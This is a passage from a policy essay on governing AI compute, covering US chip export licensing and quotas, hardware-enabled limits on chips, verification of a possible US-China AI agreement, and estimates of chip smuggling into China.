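The exemption for American companies has a similar effect, even though BIS has no better information. Suppose that 40 of the honest buyers are American and need no review. BIS then has 60 companies left to examine, 55 of them honest, and at the same error rate it wrongly refuses 11 instead of 19. The fronts are no more likely to be approved than before, but all the honest companies that BIS wrongly refuses are local.

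Real fronts would probably be worse than these in two respects. They may place much larger orders than an honest start-up. If each front wants 10,000 chips, the poorly informed review lets through 20,000 of them, and a ban becomes preferable once *w* exceeds 3.8 instead of 38. And a front can try again. If BIS approves two fronts in five, and a refused front can reapply under a new name with the same chance each time, the probability that it succeeds at least once in three attempts is

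1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78%.

BIS can prevent this only by recognising that the same people are behind all three applicants, so the ownership checks matter more than the quality of any single application.

### Broad limits or leakage

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an American advocacy group, uses this trade-off to argue for location verification. In *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, it says that without such checks BIS faces an "impossible choice" between imposing broad restrictions, which hinder smuggling but push foreign buyers towards Chinese chips, and approving more exports, which lets large numbers of chips leak. If sellers had to show that their chips were still in authorised places, BIS could approve more sales and concentrate its few investigators on missing chips.

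The November rule fits the first half of this argument well, since location data could have allowed a narrower response than licence requirements for five countries.

"Impossible" is too strong. The licence review in the example is a third option besides a broad limit and free sale, and BIS can improve it with ownership records and visits as well as location data. Location data also doesn't show who is renting the chips. Suppose that three of the five fronts ship their chips to China and the other two keep theirs in Johor for a tenant in Beijing. A perfect location check would expose the first three, but the other two would pass because their chips are where they said they would be. BIS can find those two only if it knows who their customers are.

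Having to supply information also burdens buyers. Tang and Tran warn that stricter customer checks can make foreign governments worry about American espionage and want their own computing centres. Their example is China, but a bank in Jakarta might also dislike its cloud provider being required to collect its details for the US government. If enough buyers feel that way, more monitoring would also push them towards Chinese chips, which the Action Fund hopes to avoid. This burden is probably smaller than that of being refused chips altogether.

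### Objections from the industry

Companies have until January 19, 2027 to comment on the rule, so formal objections are still coming in. The day after the announcement, Serene Nah, who heads the Asia-Pacific business of the American data-centre company Digital Realty, stressed that the rule was only interim. Operators planning data centres that will take years to pay off can't be sure its terms will last.

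The most obvious complaint about the five-country licence is that it favours American companies. Garekar describes a two-tier market in Singapore, where local and other non-American operators need licences but Amazon, Microsoft and Google do not, and suggests that the rule could end the region's data-centre boom. A Singaporean operator with no Chinese customers has done nothing to deserve this disadvantage. Singapore's government has said it is exploring with American officials "trusted access" for its companies, which sounds like a request for a similar bargain, in which local firms would get chips more easily in return for information.

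Nvidia has gone further and disputed the need for such measures. Its then chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence" of chip diversion, which the Action Fund quotes with some scorn. If he were right, the licences would burden 95 honest buyers to stop fronts that didn't exist. Huang's Senate testimony this month about smuggling has made this objection very hard to maintain.

Objections to the remote-access half are more technical. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting on the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites. BIS may count an operator's six connected data centres as one, and the operator might have to put its Chinese customers on separate machines to keep the total down. The firm also calls some of the rule's statements about earlier data-centre deals "contestable". Companies that relied on the 2009 opinion when renting chips to Chinese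 customers will want to know whether BIS now thinks they broke the law.

Another objection is that the customers will go elsewhere. Tang and Tran, writing nine months before the rule, expected that controls on one channel would shift demand to others. If a Chinese developer loses its rented cluster in Malaysia, it may look for a provider in a country with laxer enforcement, or it may pay more for smuggled chips. The November rule partly closes the first option, since it applies to American-controlled chips in any foreign data centre, but it makes smuggling more attractive. A developer that turns to smuggled chips moves its computing from a data centre whose operator keeps billing records to one that BIS can't visit.

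## Steering compute through subsidies, quotas and limits built into chips

Besides blocking chip sales and rentals to some people, governments try to give compute to people they favour or to decide how much of it a country may have. According to the visibility-first argument, they can do this only if they can tell the recipients apart.

### Public computing time

The simplest way to steer compute towards someone is to give it to them. Sastry and colleagues justify this as correcting a market failure. Companies have little reason to supply computing power for work that benefits the public but earns nothing, and large firms usually outbid universities. Unlike a dataset, which a government could open to everybody, computing time used by one researcher is unavailable to others, so someone has to choose who gets it.

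Britain's Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. Researchers apply to the national funding agency, UK Research and Innovation, with a description of their project and the number of chip-hours it needs, and the agency selects among the proposals. If the machine never stopped, it could supply

5,448 × 8,760 hours ≈ 48 million chip-hours a year.

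A project that received 10,000 of these could perform at most 7 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of a 10²⁶-operation run. The grant therefore also limits how much compute the project can use, and the operator enforces that limit by ending the user's session. Because the operator runs the machine, it knows who logged in and for how long. If a government instead pays a recipient's bill from a cloud company, it sees the recipient and the invoice but depends on the company for any other information.

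Neither government can see what the recipients would have done without the help. Suppose an agency gives ten laboratories 500 chips each for a year, and four of them would otherwise have rented the same number. The programme has added 3,000 chips to research, not 5,000, and those four laboratories have money left over. The agency could not identify them from the machine's logs. It would have to study the laboratories' budgets, and applicants have a reason to understate what they can spend. Sastry and colleagues see a similar difficulty in reserving cheap compute for poorer countries, because officials would have to check that it reached the intended recipients.

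The agency also can't tell from its own records how much compute anyone else has. Isambard-AI's chips are about 0.03% of the world's 20 million H100e. The other 99.97% hardly matters if the aim is to help British academics. But Sastry and colleagues also want governments to use subsidies for "differential technological development", which means building protective technologies before the dangerous ones they protect against. An agency can recognise a cyberdefence project from its proposal, but no applicant can tell it what attackers are building, possibly with far more chips, and so whether the defence will be ready in time.

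### National caps under the AI Diffusion Rule

A quota limits how much compute a group may have without choosing among its members. The largest attempt was the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. It left 18 close allies almost unrestricted and kept the ban on China and other embargoed countries. Most countries fell into a middle tier, where each could import chips with a combined processing performance of 790 million through 2027, or

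790,000,000 ÷ (989 × 16) ≈ 50,000 H100s.

BIS could have applied such a cap by keeping a running total of licensed sales to each country, without knowing who the buyers were or what they were doing. The cap would also have limited the harm from not knowing, since even if every licensed chip in a country had been sent on to China, the loss would have been at most about 50,000 chips.

An exception for small orders undid much of this. Burga points out in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* that each company in a middle-tier country could buy up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and that these purchases did not count towards any national limit. Thirty shell companies could therefore have bought 51,000 chips in one year, slightly more than the three-year national cap. According to Burga, a smuggler can set up a shell company online within days for a few thousand dollars, which is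 little compared with the $42.5 million that 1,700 chips cost.

The exception was meant to spare universities and small firms the paperwork, but it also brought back the need to know which companies had the same owner. Burga proposed lowering the allowance to 200 chips in countries with a high risk of diversion. The smuggler in our example would then have needed 255 shell companies, which would be harder but still feasible for someone buying over a billion dollars' worth of chips.

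The caps never limited anyone, because the Trump administration dropped the rule days before companies had to start complying with it.

### Half of American sales

The next quota came in January 2026 and covered much less. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for customers in China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X both meet these limits. *BIS paves the way for chip exports to China* (2026), a note by the law firm Willkie, explains that the rule was not the replacement for the Diffusion Rule that companies were waiting for.

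The rule limits shipments of each product to China and Macau to half of what the seller has shipped to American customers for use in the United States since the product's launch. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimates what this allows. Nvidia had sold about two million H200s. If 85% went to American users, the cap is

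2,000,000 × 85% × 50% = 850,000 chips.

Adding AMD's chip brings the total to about 890,000 H200-equivalents. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, estimates the total at up to a million (IFP, 2026).

A cap of this kind is fairly easy to check. The chips come from Taiwan, but the rule covers only exports from the United States and requires an American laboratory to test a sample from each shipment first. Every licensed chip for China therefore passes through the United States, where officials can count it. (The detour also lets the government collect a 25% import tariff.)

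The American half of the calculation is less certain than it looks, because "for use in the United States" depends on where chips ended up, which Nvidia itself has to estimate. CNAS inferred its 85% from the locations of the world's supercomputers, not from invoices. Each ten percentage points of error in that share changes the cap by 100,000 chips, and an exporter who wants to sell more has a reason to overestimate it.

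BIS tied the cap to American sales instead of China's existing compute, which would have been much harder to estimate. As a result, the cap has no fixed relation to what it is supposed to control. CNAS expected Chinese factories to make the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026, so the cap would allow imports of more than twice that. IFP put its figure of a million chips at about four times China's output. BIS can enforce the cap without knowing which estimate is right, but it would need to know that to judge how much the cap matters.

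### Conditions that nobody can count

The rule attaches other conditions to each licence, and the exporter must certify that it meets them. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* examines whether BIS could detect a false certification. The table compares the main conditions.

| Condition | Evidence that would settle it | Can BIS check? |
|---|---|---|
| The chip is below the performance limits | Laboratory tests of a sample | Yes |
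| China and Macau get at most half of American sales | Sales and shipping records | Mostly |
| No American order is delayed | Exporters' order books | Only if a customer complains |
| No foundry capacity is diverted from American customers | Foundries' order books and plans | Hardly |
| The buyer keeps forbidden users from renting the chips | Customer and login records in China | Hardly |
| Models trained on the chips do not go to undisclosed users | Records of file transfers in China | Hardly |

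The condition on foundry capacity is unusual because outsiders can doubt compliance without seeing any order book. CNAS notes that the H200 uses the same TSMC production process as the better Blackwell chips, and that TSMC's chief executive had described advanced capacity as "about three times short" of demand. If all production slots are taken, it is hard to see how TSMC could make H200s for China without displacing other orders. But to reject a particular certificate, BIS would probably have to show which American customer lost capacity, and a foundry has no commercial reason to help identify one.

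The screening conditions, including the list of remote users, are hard to enforce because the United States lacks leverage in China, as Tang and Tran pointed out. BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certificates by whatever methods it considers appropriate. But the H200 has no remote off-switch, as IAPS notes, and a company that has just bought hundreds of thousands of chips may not care much about losing the right to buy more.

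The condition is supposed to exclude military users, but even an accurate list of users might not help, because most of the Chinese army's regular AI suppliers would look like ordinary companies on it. CNAS cites research that found nearly three-quarters of the companies that had won several AI contracts from the army were civilian firms that reported no state ownership. CNAS adds that Chinese law obliges firms to assist the security services, so a cloud company could not easily refuse them access even if it had promised to.

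The title of IAPS's analysis, "Tough Guidelines, Weak Enforcement", describes the screening conditions fairly but is too harsh on the quota. BIS can limit the total number of chips without cooperation from anybody in China, but it can't decide who there benefits from them.

### What happened to the H200s

The quota has probably not blocked any sales so far. The Commerce Department approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. On July 14, 2026, six months after the rule, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that only a "trivial" quantity of chips had shipped, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August. Each company's American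 allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

China's government was the main obstacle. In early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to two unnamed people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The $2.4 billion that Nvidia earned in China in the quarter to October 25 came from licensed chips of the H200's generation. Nvidia had since stopped shipping them, and Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

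These figures are hard to reconcile. IAPS's estimate of the most the tariff could raise implies a price of about $30,000 per chip, at which Nvidia's quarterly sales come to

$2.4 billion ÷ $30,000 = 80,000 chips.

The 600,000 in Hong Kong would be worth $18 billion. Since hardly any had shipped by mid-July, most must have arrived within four months. Perhaps Nvidia doesn't record a sale until Beijing lets the chips in, or many arrived after the quarter ended. The unnamed sources may also be wrong. BIS should know how many have shipped, since every licensed shipment passes through an American laboratory, but the public doesn't, even though this is about the most closely documented route for AI chips to reach China.

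Beijing has also been steering compute, with little paperwork. CNAS reported in January that Chinese customs had told its agents not to let H200s in, while officials told technology companies not to buy them "unless necessary" and discussed exemptions for universities and research. Customs officers only need to recognise an H200 to turn it back at the border, but officials have to look at each company's plans to decide whether its purchase is necessary. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s by November, so officials were evidently making some of those decisions.

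### A government that buys the chips itself

Sastry and colleagues describe a compute reserve, which is similar to a quota but more flexible. One or more governments would buy most or all of the leading chips at market prices, then decide how fast to resell them or rent them out. In their example, the officials running the reserve conclude that AI is advancing somewhat too quickly, so they fill only half of each order from the past six months. They keep the remaining chips for at least another six months and could use them to earn money on less risky work in the meantime.

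The reserve needs to know how many chips customers have ordered, and it does because it is the only seller. It doesn't have to judge its customers, but they will soon learn to predict how it fills orders. A company that wants 50,000 chips and expects to get half its order will ask for 100,000. To prevent this, the reserve would have to find out how many chips each buyer really needs, and it would then be choosing among users. Nobody has set up such a body, and Sastry and colleagues also worry that it might have too much power.

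### Limits that travel with the chip

Subsidies and quotas take effect before or during a sale. Some researchers want to build limits into the chip itself, so that the limits would bind anyone who has it, including smugglers unknown to officials.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a proposal called "offline licensing", in which cryptographic keys act as temporary passwords for chips. Each key unlocks a certain amount of computation, which the chip counts down as it works. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until its operator obtains a new key. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls this a controllable pause button, because a government could halt computation on chips that it sold long ago.

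Its attraction is that officials wouldn't have to find a missing chip. They would just not renew it. How much the new owner could do in the meantime depends on the allowance. Imagine that 50,000 H100s disappear the day after receiving enough for thirty days at full speed. Before they stop, they can perform

50,000 × (2 × 10¹⁵ per second) × (2.6 × 10⁶ seconds) = 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations,

more than enough for a 10²⁶ run. With a one-week allowance the total is 6 × 10²⁵, which is not enough. Shorter licences are safer but make honest owners depend more heavily on the office that issues the keys, whose computers would then be a very attractive target.

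An expiring licence works best against theft, because the owner of a stolen server reports it and the office cancels its keys. A front company instead keeps requesting keys for the chips it bought in Singapore and sends the keys to the people running those chips in Shenzhen. To catch this, the office has to require something the front company can't supply, such as proof that the chips are still in Singapore or a convincing account of who is using them. The office therefore still needs information after the sale, but under an expiring licence the owner has to provide it or lose the use of the chip.

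Another proposal is to sell chips in small, fixed sets, where each chip could form fast links only with others in its set. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of software that blocks training a model on more than 16 chips at once. Sixteen H100s running at their rated peak would need 99 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, but they could still serve a small model to customers or analyse medical scans.

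This is probably the least demanding of the built-in limits, because the set stays the same size whoever owns it and nobody has to renew anything. It separates large training runs from most other work without anyone having to observe the work. It does less to prevent misuse that needs only a few chips. Ansari also lists distributed training, in which developers split a run between poorly connected groups of chips, among the main threats to governing AI through compute. If American laboratories can still buy unrestricted chips, the seller has to know which customers should get which version, and smugglers would try to buy the unrestricted one.

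In a third version, each job needs approval, and the chip runs a program only if an official body has signed it. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, that body might need substantial access to the developer's algorithms to judge what it was signing. It would need to know more than under any other measure considered here, and developers would strongly object.

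### Is the limit still there?

All these designs require checking whether a chip's limit still works instead of where the chip is. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* notes that limits in firmware, the built-in software that operates a chip, could be introduced fairly quickly, but well-funded opponents might tamper with them. Limits in the circuits would be harder to remove but slower to introduce.

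Ansari compares three ways of counting a chip's operations. The cheapest would adapt counters that the H100 already has, but engineers designed these for debugging, and an owner can reach them through the firmware. Another puts a separate processor in a sealed enclosure, where it monitors everything going in and out of the AI chip. The third spreads about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each of which can shut off part of its essential circuitry. At up to 40,000 transistors per block they would take

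10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors,

or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Silicon is therefore not the main cost. The difficulty is making the blocks withstand an owner who has the chip on a workbench and plenty of time.

Ansari thinks governments should settle for chips that show when somebody has tried to break them, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, because this is more realistic than insisting on unbreakable chips. But an inspector has to look at a seal to know that it is broken, so a government relying on such chips would need to know where they were. If a chip has vanished, only a limit that holds without inspection is useful. Burga wants tampering to take time or money for every chip, so that breaking one does not unlock 50,000.

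For this reason Burga would not use such limits to justify sales to China or Russia, where a state could put its best engineers to work on defeating them. In allied and neutral countries, Burga would use them to reward companies that buy chips with approved security features. A company there could still buy 1,700 of these chips a year without a licence, but only 200 chips that lacked the features. If the features later turned out to be easy to defeat, the government would be no worse off than under the old allowance. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that many buyers in third countries would like a way to prove that they are complying with their licences. It also notes that a country enforcing its own export controls does not need foreign governments to trust the mechanism, which makes this one of the easier uses.

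None of this on-chip technology is ready. In April 2026 Ansari classed on-chip metering, which expiring licences depend on, as technically plausible but without a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that the leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that it would take four more years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If the companies began now, that would be between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The 20 million H100e already in data centres would still have no such limit, and neither would chips from a manufacturer that declined to take part.

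### When it matters who the user is

A rough test of whether a measure requires knowledge of individual users is to imagine two buyers in the same country swapping identities. The swap changes nothing under a national cap, because both buyers count towards the same total, or when both are buying fixed sets. But if one buyer supplies the Chinese army, the H200 rule's screening conditions should produce a different result after the swap, so BIS has to know which buyer is which. Whether an expiring licence requires this knowledge depends on what the office asks before it renews a key.

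Officials therefore have to tell recipients apart to steer compute to particular people, but not to change how much a whole group gets. Even to steer it, they don't need to know where all the world's chips are. The agency that allocates time on Isambard-AI has to know only about its own applicants, who answer its questions because they get no time otherwise. BIS asks Chinese buyers some of the same questions before it licenses H200s. If an Isambard-AI applicant's answer turns out to be false, the operator can close the account, but by the time BIS discovers that a buyer's answer was false, the chips are already in China.

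## Agreements between rival states, where each must be able to check the other

The United States did not need China's consent to stop selling it Blackwell chips, but a mutual limit requires both governments to agree. If both promised not to train models above a certain size, each would give up models it could otherwise build. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that such restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. Each government therefore has to know how it would check the other before it signs.

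### How good must the checks be?

Suppose two states consider banning training runs above some limit. The numbers below are invented and measure how good each outcome is for each state.

| Outcome | Pay-off to the first state | Pay-off to the second state |
|---|---|---|
| Both comply | 10 | 10 |
| No agreement, and both race | 4 | 4 |
| The first cheats, the second finds out in time, and both race | 4 | 4 |
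| The first cheats and finishes its model in secret | 16 | 0 |

If the second state has a chance *p* of finding out in time, the first can expect

4*p* + 16(1 − *p*) = 16 − 12*p*

from cheating and 10 from complying. Complying is at least as good once *p* reaches 50%, so the checks can be far from perfect.

If *p* is only 30%, cheating is worth 12.4. Each government can make the same calculation for its rival, and will expect the rival to cheat. A state that complies while its rival cheats gets 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 on average, less than the 4 it would get from an open race. So neither state signs, although both would prefer a working agreement to the race.

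The threshold depends on the stakes. If a secret model were worth 40 instead of 16, *p* would have to be at least

(40 − 10) ÷ (40 − 4) ≈ 83%.

Harsher penalties reduce the chance of detection needed to deter cheating. If a cheat who got caught ended up with −8, a 25% chance of detection would be enough in the original example. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that starts with sanctions but permits sabotage and even air strikes as a last resort. A state will be deterred only if it believes that it could be caught and would then be punished, so a spying method it doesn't suspect has no deterrent effect.

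False alarms raise the threshold for *p* because they make complying less attractive. If a compliant state faced a 20% chance of a false accusation that ended the agreement, its expected payoff from complying would fall to 8.8, and *p* would have to be at least 60%. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) concludes from nuclear arms control that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking.

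States would comply without any checks in one case. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that expects superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. A government that shared this view would value a successful secret project at less than 10, so it would have no reason to cheat. But it would still need to know that its rival shared the view, which it couldn't confirm by inspection.

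### Checks that come too late

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, analyse a similar choice over many periods. In their main model one state may arm in secret and the other watches, but they get similar results when both can arm. An agreement without inspections is possible if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*.

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the two states' combined savings from keeping the agreement, *G* is how much more a cheating state gets from succeeding than from being caught, and *k* is the cost of trying. The factor δ, slightly below 1, discounts the future. The left side is the most that a cheating state can lose, weighted by the chance of exposure, and the right side is what it expects to gain.

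Faster training makes cheating harder to deter. If a state has a 20% chance each month of noticing a secret training run, it has a 1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59% chance of noticing a four-month run but a 36% chance of noticing a two-month run. Only the first probability is high enough to support the agreement in the example.

Coe and Vaynman's model is probably too optimistic in one respect when applied to AI. Coe and Vaynman assume that a state that cheats successfully reveals its new weapons at once to gain bargaining power, but a government with a forbidden AI system could keep it secret and use it for hacking or research.

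### What inspectors take home

If satellites and spies can't provide enough certainty, states can let inspectors in, but Coe and Vaynman argue that most arms control fails at this step. An inspection has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but it may also reveal secrets that the other side could use in a war or an arms race. In the two-state example, suppose inspectors learn so much about a rival's data centres that breaking the agreement and attacking the data centres would be worth 11. The inspecting state would then prefer to attack, and its rival, foreseeing this, would refuse the inspections.

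Their clearest case is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The disputed sites included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office responsible for both hiding weapons programmes and protecting him. The United States was trying to overthrow the government at the time, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had weapons to hide, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

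For AI, the most sensitive secrets are where an inspector would want to look. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, proposes that developers declare their models, training data and code, any of which a rival could use immediately. Declaring who owns which chips and where they are is less dangerous. It could give an enemy a list of targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted the same risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

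Baker and colleagues' main proposal is to automate the checking. Both states would inspect and physically guard a small computing cluster. The developer would load its model and records onto the cluster, which would run tests both sides had agreed on and output only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail". Security features in AI chips could do something similar, and Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic. But Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the current versions.

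### Missiles and training runs

The United States and the Soviet Union solved a similar problem in the 1980s, when they negotiated the removal of all their land-based intermediate-range missiles. Satellites could not track mobile launchers, so the United States first demanded inspections anywhere and at any time. American officials later realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms either. They then proposed giving inspectors access to only one missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman credit this change, together with a Soviet reassessment of the risks, for the 1987 treaty.

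The guarded cluster is meant to do the same job as that sensor, but the job is much harder. A banned missile has a known size and shape, whereas a forbidden training run uses the same chips as a permitted one. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the dilemma this causes for governments that want to restrict a technology's military use without losing its civilian use. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft, partly because a factory could switch quickly from making airliners to making bombers.

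Coe and Vaynman also compare a ban on producing material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Producing the material takes large plants and a long time, so inspectors can watch a few civilian sites. But a state could quickly turn the material into a weapon at any of many military bases. Making AI chips resembles producing bomb material, since it takes a few enormous factories, while training a model is closer to building the weapon. The comparison therefore favours treaties that track chips from the factory onwards over treaties that try to recognise forbidden training runs later.

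A nuclear limit also stays meaningful for longer than a limit on compute. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which reaching a given level of ability takes a third as many operations each year. If this continued for three years, a developer would need only 3.7 × 10²² operations to do what takes 10²⁴ today. Their treaty would therefore restrict research into better algorithms as well as large training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways of checking such a ban, some of them aimed at secret projects. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, which makes interviews feasible, but inspectors can't check research by counting it, as they can with chips.

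### What the proposals would count

Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Anyone with chips worth more than 16 H100e, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. At half their rated peak, sixteen H100s would take two years to reach the upper limit:

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵ per second) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds.

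The plan is to bring clusters above 10,000 H100e under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, and those above 100 by day 100. The smallest clusters would take until the second year.

Baker and colleagues target only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. They list four ways to cheat: giving a false account of a declared run, declaring a forbidden run and hoping that nobody notices, running something undeclared in a known data centre, and using a hidden data centre. A sensible state that wanted to cheat would choose the way least likely to be caught. If inspectors had a 90% chance of catching each of the first three but only a 40% chance of finding a hidden data centre, the state would use a hidden one, and a 40% chance of detection is too low to support the agreement in the example.

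A second, independent method with a 40% chance of finding the hidden site would raise the total to 1 − 0.6² = 64%. This is why Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of checks:

- security features inside the chips,
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips,
- sensors that measure power use, for example,
- whistleblower programmes,
- interviews with staff,
- national intelligence.

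They expect that states could get around the first three until researchers solve a long list of problems. Governments could start on the other three almost immediately, though nobody knows how well they would work. Those three are also not fully independent of each other, since a government that can frighten whistleblowers can also coach interviewees.

### Chips that nobody declared

Scher and colleagues argue that a treaty should cover existing chips as well as new ones, although new chips would be much easier to track. They reason that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the total becomes. If declarations were voluntary, China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

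Inspectors would compare the declarations with several years of sales records, then investigate discrepancies through informants, electricity data and site visits. They might even visit every aluminium smelter, because a smelter uses enough power to hide the consumption of a large data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also recommends tracking chips rather than relying on detecting secret data centres.

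*How to Catch a GPU* distinguishes three tasks: watching declared sites, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. As clusters get smaller, finding hidden chips is the first of these to fail. The paper cites a satellite-image classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100e, but missed all the smaller ones. That threshold rests on a single analysis, and according to the paper, more effort or the methods of intelligence agencies might reveal smaller sites. The paper concludes that if a state hides its data centres, nobody can rule out one with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100e.

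Whether such a site would ruin the treaty depends on the limit, and a stricter limit is much harder to verify. At half their rated peak, 10,000 H100s would pass 10²⁴ operations in 28 hours but would need more than three years to pass 10²⁷, the limit in two of the proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares.

The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would let a state that suspects a hidden site request a challenge inspection, modelled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The host country would have 24 hours to open the site, and no country would have to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year. But the treaty's Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. The other would probably treat a refusal as a sign of guilt, as happens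 in nuclear non-proliferation, but it would still not know what was at the site.

*How to Catch a GPU* assumes that each country carries out the controls properly at home, and does not model how the United States and China would confirm this about each other. Scher and colleagues would give both countries all the data that the treaty's inspectors collect and let each run its own checks. This approach relies heavily on each country's spies.

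### Treaties without inspections

States have, however, signed arms agreements with no inspections. The Washington and London naval treaties restrained the building of large warships until the mid-1930s, and the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced limits on nuclear missiles in 1972.

Coe and Vaynman reply that governments could see what they needed to without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident of hearing about any new one. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but SALT I succeeded after satellites improved. These treaties show that inspections are sometimes unnecessary, but not that states will limit weapons they can't see.

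The Biological Weapons Convention, also from 1972, is a better example for the sceptic. It had no system of verification, and the rival powers signed it anyway. But the Soviet Union then ran a huge secret weapons programme for years. So governments can sign an agreement without being able to check it, especially if they don't much want the weapons, but they can't rely on a rival that does want them.

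Governments would still need visibility if they threatened their rivals instead of negotiating. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) consider a world in which states hold back AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. They doubt this would be stable unless each state could see much of what the others were doing.

The American and Chinese governments have announced less than any of these proposals would require. On November 20, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how this will work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Counting chips would not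 help either side check whether the other was complying, because the same chips could run the same targeting program whether or not an officer approved each strike.

Four days after Bessent's remarks, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which argues that verification could let the two countries cooperate on more AI risks. Panda recommends doing the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely, and proposes an exchange between verification experts.

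## What smuggling shows about partial visibility

Smugglers have been hiding AI chips from American officials for years, though no inspector has yet had to look for chips hidden in breach of a treaty. Several researchers have tried to estimate how many chips have been smuggled, and Epoch AI made the most thorough attempt in April 2026. Its median estimate is that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, about a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's. The 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the true number is at the bottom of that range, most smuggled chips have already led to an indictment or an investigation, while if it is at the top, smugglers brought in more than half of China's compute. These figures cover only chips that entered China, not the ones that Chinese companies rent in Johor and elsewhere.

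A smuggled chip has to leave a legal sales channel and reach someone in China, who usually buys it from a dealer. Epoch AI therefore estimated total smuggling in two ways, from the chips that disappeared on the way to their declared buyers and from the market for banned chips inside China.

### A dozen alleged cases

For the first estimate, Epoch AI collected cases from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025, excluding attempts it knew had failed.

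| Alleged case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Four individuals, with 2,000 to 5,600 chips each | 14,800 | 14,800 |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 |
| ALX Solutions | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Three small cases | 466 | 147 |
| Total (as given by Epoch AI, with rounding) | 157,000 | 282,000 |

Most of these are allegations that no court has tested. The figure for Hao Global is firmer because it comes from a plea deal. The two largest cases account for about 90% of the compute, so the total depends mostly on what happened at two companies. Without Megaspeed, the total would be two-fifths lower.

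Epoch AI then adjusts the total in both directions. Some of the chips may never have reached China, so it assumes that between half and all of the servers in the Supermicro case did, and between none and all of the 50,000 chips in the Megaspeed case. It also discounts the total for inaccurate reporting, using a median accuracy of 80%. Finally, it divides by the detection rate to account for smuggling that neither the authorities nor reporters have noticed.

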